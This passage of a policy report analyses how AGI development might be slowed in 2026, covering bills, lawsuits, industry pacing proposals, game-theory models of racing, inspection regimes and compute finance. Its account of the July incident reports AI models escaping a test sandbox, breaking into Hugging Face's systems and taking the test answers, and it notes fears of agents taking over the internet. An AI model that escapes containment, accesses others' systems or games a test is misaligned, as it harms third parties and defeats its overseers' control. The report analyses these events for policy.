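This is a good answer while progress depends on very large training runs. If better algorithms let developers get the same result with a tenth of the chips, a limit based on the size of today's training runs would not cover the new systems. Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long halt, as money and talent move to other industries. That seems plausible for a halt of decades but not for the first year or two, when developers would still have their staff and chips. A limit on training also would not affect the software around a finished model, and such software made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's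 score on ARC Prize's games.

The AI accident that most alarmed Congress in 2026 happened during an internal test, which is evidence against the claim that politicians ignore internal research.

### The accidents of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had turned off some of their safeguards for the test. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Anthropic later warned that its own models had also escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

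People disagree about what kind of accident this was. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the popular description of the models as having "gone rogue". It argues that language models have no intentions and that the responsibility is entirely OpenAI's, since the company trained its models to be persistent, removed safeguards and left them running for weeks without enough supervision. This disagreement matters for what legislators do next. If a careless company caused the accident, the natural remedy is to make companies pay for the damage they cause, and development can continue, but the case for stopping development is much stronger if nobody can control the technology.

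Politicians reacted quickly. Two days after the disclosure, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

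Hawley favours liability. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told a hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

Other senators were responding to a resignation rather than an accident. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating.

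The event closest to Klee's military accident, though far deadlier, was a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. Maven, a US military system that uses AI, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war. Newsweek wrote in November that press reports citing US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings.

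Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike, and said that a human makes the final decision.

The deaths of children at Minab have not made AI as hard to develop as nuclear power. Hawley and Van Hollen instead cited the attack on Hugging Face's computers when they questioned OpenAI, as did House members when they set up a new group on AI safety in November. Minab probably had less political effect partly because the cause of the strike is still in dispute, whereas OpenAI admitted within days that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The children were also foreigners killed in a war, which may have weakened the political response to their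 deaths in the United States. An accident seems to need both victims and a clear connection to AI before it can set off the backlash that Klee describes.

The new House group has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans, even though the White House firmly opposes regulating AI. Smalley reports that its leaders cited Americans' "well-documented concerns" about the technology. Opinion polls are an uncertain guide to how politicians will respond, because a voter who tells a pollster that AI is frightening may still choose a candidate based on food prices. For Klee's argument to hold, people must care enough to protest in large numbers or change their votes. Local opposition to data centres is currently a more practical obstacle because residents can object to a particular building.

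### Bills, lawsuits and limits in force

Several proposals in Congress would go well beyond investigations. The House bill of July is one. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced another in September, and Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three more in December:

| Proposal | Main provisions | Likely effect on developing AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Bans superintelligent AI and pauses advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules | Would stop development, at least for a time |
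| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harm to third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Could slow development directly |
| Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Would mainly delay release |
| Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Sets up a regulator and evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Depends on how often the regulator blocks a model |

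The last three would all let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take effect only after 18 months. If Congress had passed it that week, those parts would have taken effect in June 2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

Congress has a poor record of passing laws on technology. ABC News notes that even narrow attempts have failed, and that a bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, but Congress did little in response. The new interest from both parties makes a law more likely than it was then, but the president could still veto one.

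Courts could act without Congress. In September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order forbidding the company and its AI agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Even if the group won, OpenAI could keep training more capable models, though it would have to contain them better.

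A lawsuit filed on 12 November is much more ambitious. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A victory would bring the kind of halt that Klee predicted, but a judge would have to use a law about business conduct to stop a field's leading companies. Chinese developers would also remain free to continue.

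By early December 2026, the publicised accident had happened and political opposition was growing, but the heavy regulation that Klee expected to follow had not arrived. Development had become slightly slower or more expensive in places, mostly because of companies' own decisions. OpenAI said in July that it had introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity" while it fixed the flaws. It later delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safeguards, but still launched the model six weeks after disclosing the accident.

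There was little sign that investors were leaving because of a backlash. Fortune reported that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public in October, an odd time to do so if the company expected investors to flee. METR also found that research progress at Anthropic was speeding up. But five months is a short time to judge a prediction about decades, and another accident could change the politics quickly.

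Governments have imposed some binding limits, mainly on the use and release of models. The US order in June, for example, restricted access to two of Anthropic's models but not the company's research. New EU powers were due to take effect in August, and American states are writing their own rules, as LaCasse notes. No US federal law limits how capable a model a company may train, so an American developer that knew how to build AGI could legally do so.

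## A deliberate slowdown by developers and governments

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own industry. Most of them want "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow without stopping their growth entirely. AGI in this section means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Some of the proposals would hardly delay AGI because they concern systems far beyond that level, while others could delay it for decades.

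### What a slowdown could limit

| Limit on | What an inspector could look at | How progress could continue anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | Chips, electricity use and the length of training runs | Better algorithms get more out of the same compute |
| Capability | Scores on agreed tests | Developers improve skills that the tests miss |
| Release | Which models customers can use | The company uses the model for its own research |
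| AI's role in research | Records of what a company's models are doing | Staff pass off research as ordinary programming |

Limiting the release of models delays AGI the least. Limiting the use of AI in research would directly reduce the kind of speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, and the economics blog Noahpinion calls this the biggest question in the debate about pacing. Compliance with such a limit is hard to check, because a researcher who asks a model to fix a training script looks much like any other programmer.

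A company could police its own compliance with a slowdown, or outside evaluators working in its offices, a national regulator or inspectors from a rival country could do so. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks damaging its reputation and perhaps losing staff, and a law could add fines or let a court stop a training run. States are harder to punish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, mention severe economic sanctions but find few concrete enforcement proposals that would be likely to work.

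### The 2026 proposals

An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. A few days later, Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures from employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down. They say they want help because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

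Altman said an attack had forced OpenAI to briefly pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the models that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage only because they were not more capable. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

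Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same continuing access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei notes that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

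Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two of research on current models could now greatly reduce the risk. Within two days, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other company heads, including Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, were backing the call.

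Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and general pacing of the most advanced models. The government could block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

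That wait would delay research by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the older model. If the new model would have made research 30% faster, a 90-day wait would delay progress by about 21 days. If it would have made research 1.8 times as fast, as Claude Fable 5 did compared with Opus 4.6 in METR's small experiment, the delay would be 40 days. Over several generations of models, such waits could delay AGI by some months, but not by decades. Amodei doesn't want a delay of decades, since he considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

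OpenAI's proposal concerns what comes after AGI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman ask companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what its makers want, could be beyond human control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. But a system that only matched people would presumably be within any such limit, and they call it imperative to keep building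 smarter AI.

### Measuring capability by perplexity

A shared limit needs a shared measure. A week before Altman and Brockman's statement, Pachocki had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a 10% chance would have a perplexity of 10, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and it still distinguishes between models that get full marks on ordinary tests.

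Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. These are serious problems. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the floor could still use it to improve its models. Software around a finished model can also make it more capable without changing its perplexity, as OpenAI's memory features did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's games. A developer could game the measure by making a model report less confidence in all its predictions, which raises its perplexity without changing its best guesses.

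Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but his criticism does not depend on that. A floor on perplexity might still be useful alongside other limits, because it would at least restrain the part of training that consists of predicting text.

### Stricter plans and a looser one

Other groups want governments to stop the most advanced AI development. The Center for AI Safety reported that over 50,000 people signed a 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, wants governments to slow or pause development by international agreement. It published its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026.

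Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have drafted the most detailed version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances in capability but let people go on using today's AI. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would treat any unauthorised development that exceeds the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended. If states kept to it, an agreement like this could prevent AGI for as long as it lasted.

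The White House wants much less. On 29 September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering making the accord binding. Even legally required audits would not by themselves slow development.

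### Whose interests a slowdown serves

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes an industry shaping rules to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for newcomers. The charge has some force, because a large company can afford permanent evaluators and formal risk assessments more easily than a small one, and if every developer must wait equally long between models, whoever is ahead stays ahead. But a speed limit would most hurt the company that gains the most from using AI in its research, which may well be Anthropic. Amodei's motives have no bearing on whether AI research is speeding up, which METR has measured.

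Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on 18 November calls it "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build such AI first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Without the old commitments, outsiders have to trust the company to reach that conclusion against its own commercial interest.

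Anthropic has made some sacrifices. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training.

Sceptics doubt that there is much to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. Another critic in the article thinks the growing share of code that AI writes shows only that AI is helpful. That was a fair response to counts of code, but METR's October assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence than those counts.

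### Why developers speed up while asking to slow down

METR found in its assessment of Anthropic that development accelerated during these months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 37 days after its chief scientist signed the July letter, and had released a successor by the time Altman and Brockman made their proposal. The companies' leaders may be insincere, though they might well have acted the same way if they were sincere.

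Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race. The table shows what the first one gets, and higher numbers are better.

| First developer's choice | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

A developer gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a public call for everyone to slow down is consistent with it, because each developer would be better off if both paused.

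The result changes if racing is dangerous even for the winner, who might lose control of the system. Say this danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, and let *p* be the chance that the other developer pauses. Pausing is then worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when

3*p* > 1 + *p*, which means *p* > ½

A developer that believes in the danger will still race if it thinks its rival probably will, and having more rivals makes racing more likely. Six companies signed the White House accord, so each has five rivals among the signatories. If one company racing is enough to spoil a pause and the companies decide independently, each rival must be about 87% likely to pause for there to be a 50% chance that all five do.

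Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the same kind of reasoning to states. They define AGI more strictly than this section does, as AI at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. As they describe it, the case for racing is that the first state to build AGI could dominate all the others. They reply that a race increases several separate risks, including war to stop a rival from winning. They add that racing at double speed halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models, and legislatures and diplomats can't work twice as fast to compensate.

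They also doubt that the winner would dominate anyone. A rival only slightly behind might be able to defend itself, and could catch up by stealing the leader's model. On one five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, but keeping out the most determined state hackers requires level 5.

Based on these arguments, they change the payoffs in steps. They start with the numbers in the table above, except that two racers get 2 each, then lower that to 1 because of the risks. They lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because domination is uncertain, and say that racing is then no longer the dominant choice. But with those numbers, racing still never does worse than pausing, and it does better if the other side races. Their case depends on the final step, in which they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation would bring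 further benefits. Pausing is then the better choice if the chance that the other side pauses is more than one-third. They warn readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers, so neither one-third nor one-half is an estimate of how much trust real governments need.

The hardest case for them is a rival who is certain to race, because most of the danger then exists whatever anyone else does. They decline to say what a state should do then, but argue that no rival is certain to race and that racing makes a rival more likely to join in. In 2025 they also thought that no race between states had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. That became harder to believe after the White House told companies to press ahead.

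### What inspection would change

Verification can increase trust directly, since a developer that can see its rival's idle chips has less need to guess. It also makes cheating less attractive. In the original game, where racing always paid, suppose that both developers agree to pause and that each will start racing if it catches the other. A cheat who stays hidden gets 4, and one whom the other catches early gets 1. If the chance of early discovery is *d*, cheating is worth

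4(1 − *d*) + *d* = 4 − 3*d*

Cheating is worth less on average than the 3 points from keeping the agreement once *d*, the chance of discovery, is above one-third. If discovery also brings a penalty worth 2 points, *d* only has to be above one-fifth. So inspectors don't have to catch every violation, but they have to catch enough of them before the cheater finishes the model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of embedded evaluators. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that a competitor deciding whether to slow down would have had to accept the conclusion on trust. Evaluators could instead report privately to a regulator, but that helps only if rivals trust the regulator.

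*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an August paper from MIRI, gives the most complete account of what inspectors would do under an agreement between countries. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory and restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute. Because existing models could keep running, inspectors would need to tell chips training a new model from chips answering customers' questions. The methods for doing so are still prototypes that might not withstand a determined state. If nobody trusted these methods, governments could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but people would lose AI services they already use.

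The START treaties are a precedent for intrusive inspection. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But algorithms are harder to inspect than missiles, and Barnett suggests that inspectors might have to interview AI researchers regularly about their work.

### Could the United States and China agree?

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. In May, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had discussed working together on guardrails for the technology (Salvador, 2026, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*). When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026)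 quotes closely matching statements from both governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

A channel like this could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), the summit produced few breakthroughs, and while Xi said AI must develop under human control, Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

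Official Chinese warnings about AI became stronger in November, when Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The essay gives some support to Trevor Klee's prediction that the party would restrain AI to protect its own control. But it is only an essay, and a government that is behind in a race has an obvious reason to talk about the dangers of racing.

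China seems to be behind in compute. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. This gap gives China a reason to support a cap on training compute, because a cap would hold back American companies first, and Chinese ones could catch up until they reached the cap too. But Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks an agreement, and Chinese officials might see that combination as a way to make their disadvantage permanent.

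The gap in compute also gives American companies some room to slow down without a treaty, but less than the size of the gap suggests. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If Chinese developers did not wait too, one or two 90-day waits that each set progress back three to six weeks would use up much of that three-month lead. Model theft could shrink it further.

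If talks fail, states could slow each other down by force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, under which governments would sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first covertly and, as a last resort, with missiles. The two are unsure whether this would be wise. Sabotage would probably only delay AI, since it can't undo improvements in algorithms, and a mistaken belief about activity in a data centre could start a war.

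An agreement to share information about accidents is already in place, but a binding limit on capability looks unlikely in the next year or two. Trump would have to change his mind about the danger, and both governments would have to accept foreign inspectors. Another accident could make these changes more likely, as could a Chinese model that behaved like OpenAI's did in July.

### How governments could lose the ability to slow AI

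Governments that decide to wait for clearer evidence may find that they have waited too long. Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken their power to restrain AI and judges how easily each could be reversed:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new methods that need much less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can survive without human help |
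| Difficult to reverse | AI chips spreading out of sight; more chip makers to watch; training spread over many small sites; failure of restrictions on research; public dependence on AI; power shifting away from the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to deceive chip monitoring; lobbying by AI companies; refusal to admit inspectors; unwillingness to punish violations |

The political obstacles to a slowdown are mostly reversible, since a new president can accept inspectors whom the last one refused. Algorithmic progress is a more lasting obstacle because nobody can make researchers forget a better algorithm. Estimates that Barnett cites suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then 100 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building, would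 be enough in a little over six years at the slower rate, or about 20 months at the faster rate.

A finished model is even harder to control than the resources needed to build it. A model may need tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few to run. The largest downloadable models are about a terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove it had done so. Barnett therefore thinks governments need to act before a dangerous model exists.

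Barnett defines such a model very broadly, to include any system that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. METR noted that Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, so on Barnett's definition the window may be partly closed. A narrower definition would leave governments more time, and today's models still can't do the most important parts of AI research without people.

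Barnett's institute has long argued for halting advanced AI, and the paper gives more attention to ways of losing control than to ways of regaining it. For example, governments might search for hidden chips far more urgently than they would now if AI did serious harm. But the paper recommends modest measures that would not slow AI by themselves. Governments would record where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip-making equipment in few countries. Barnett wants governments to start now because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise in advance the model that would make a later slowdown impossible.

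## Shortages of money, chips and electricity, and the effect of war

A treaty could stop compute from growing, but so could investors losing confidence or a navy blockading Taiwan, and neither would have to believe that AGI is dangerous. In this section, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, whether or not firms adopt it.

### Why progress has needed more compute

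Developers use compute to train models, to test research ideas and to run finished models for customers. Training has needed much more of it over time because the returns diminish in a regular way. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a small power of the compute that trains it:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Later researchers revised the numbers, and reinforcement learning now improves models in other ways, but steady progress has still coincided with compute multiplying every year.

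Epoch AI has published two estimates of that growth. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The slower figure is the better guide to the next few years, because total capacity can't grow faster than the additions to it for long.

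AI companies need money to buy chips, data centres to house them, and electricity to run them. People who study these needs disagree about which is the tightest constraint. A Stanford course page names energy. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with an analyst named Patel, names advanced chips, especially memory. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, names capital.

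The main shortage seems to differ from company to company. In late 2026 Microsoft was waiting for data centre capacity, OpenAI was struggling to raise cash, and Chinese developers had trouble getting the best chips.

### What the spending has to earn

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before, according to calculations from their results in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, which is nearly three times the level of two years ago according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing'" of AI.

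The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter, every company except Microsoft had negative free cash flow.

A simple example shows what such spending has to earn. Suppose companies buy $500 billion of equipment and it lasts five years. It costs them $100 billion a year. If half of each dollar of revenue is left after staff, electricity and everything else except the equipment (a 50% margin), they need $200 billion of revenue a year to break even. The result is sensitive to both assumptions:

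| Useful life of the equipment | Revenue needed at a 30% margin | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $556 billion a year | $333 billion | $238 billion |
| 5 years | $333 billion | $200 billion | $143 billion |
| 6 years | $278 billion | $167 billion | $119 billion |

Google expects its servers to last about six years. If better chips made them worthless after three, the revenue needed would double. The table also includes no return for investors. If they want 10% a year, the $200 billion becomes about $264 billion.

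The $500 billion in the example is close to what the four companies spend on equipment in a year. About 65% of Google's latest infrastructure investment went on servers and networking, and the same share of the four companies' $730 billion would be $475 billion. If they kept buying $500 billion of equipment every year, they would eventually have five years' worth in use at once and would need $1 trillion of revenue a year to pay for it.

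Actual revenue is far lower but growing fast. OpenAI's annual rate of sales was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) reports, from the company's filing to sell shares, that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter, a rate of $46 billion a year. Together that is nearly $100 billion a year, or half of what one year's equipment needs to earn in the basic example.

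This comparison is too harsh in one respect, since cloud companies sell AI services to many other customers, and Google and Meta use AI to sell advertising. But adding cloud revenue to the developers' revenue would count some money twice, because the developers pay cloud companies to rent chips.

Anthropic looks quite capable of covering its costs. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. At the end of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars.

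OpenAI's position is weaker. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027. Revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But annualized revenue at the end of November was no higher than two months earlier, so meeting the 2027 forecast would take a quick return to growth. EconoTimes reports that the company was running nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter.

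Investors have started to worry. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 13% in a day in October, their largest one-day fall ever, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes part of the fall to fears that AI will take business from Google's search engine. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it went public in November at a value of $1.5 trillion, which then slipped to $1.4 trillion. The Information has also reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which could be early signs of a glut.

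Other evidence points to a shortage. Microsoft's finance chief said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output is apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A shortage and falling rental rates can coexist for a while, because servers can't be used without a building and a power supply. But if rental rates keep falling through 2027, it will be hard to argue that compute is scarce.

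In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's plans that financing is unlikely to stop frontier compute from growing in the near future. This is convincing for Anthropic, which held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public, but less so for OpenAI.

### How a loss of confidence would reach research

A loss of confidence would affect OpenAI early. Dina reports that at the start of December OpenAI was still trying to complete a reduced funding round of $20 billion and had given investors more time. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. In July it told investors to expect a total cash outflow of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030.

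If investors refused to cover that, OpenAI would have to spend less or earn more from the compute it has. Research would probably lose chips first, because experiments may bring in money next year, while serving customers brings it in this month. The company might survive and even become profitable, but its next model would come later.

Developers often have to buy compute before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. In April Anthropic had bought too little, and its customers ran into usage limits and outages. It has since signed long contracts worth $630 billion, and it must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Even over ten years, that would average $44 billion a year, nearly all of its revenue at the second-quarter rate.

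Such contracts might help research in a mild slump, because the company has to pay for the chips anyway and researchers could use the ones that customers don't want. But they could bankrupt the company if the slump is long.

Cloud companies would then order fewer chips, and chipmakers would postpone new factories. Because factories take years to build, a crash in 2027 might reduce the supply of computing power most in 2029 or 2030, after investors had regained confidence.

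A drop in cloud orders would be enough to start this, even without a loss of faith in AGI. Amazon and Google justify the spending by demand for cloud services. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results, and the latest count for both companies was zero.

Funding for AI research collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s. Both collapses lasted years, but research recovered. They followed systems that had disappointed their users, whereas a crash now could happen while models were still improving quickly. Some companies would still have cash and could buy or rent chips cheaply from those that didn't. After the dot-com crash of 2000, internet companies made good use of the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. AI chips lose their value much sooner than cable, though, so a five-year AI slump would waste most of what companies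 had bought during the boom.

### Chips and memory

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* reports that demand for them still exceeds supply. Spending more cannot quickly end the shortage because the supply chain depends on a few firms. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses those machines to make most of the world's advanced chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.

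Memory matters because a language model has to read a large part of its stored numbers for each step of its output. If the memory can't deliver them fast enough, an expensive processor sits idle. Patel expects an "enormous incoming memory crunch" and thinks memory and processors, not electricity, will be the tightest limits by 2030.

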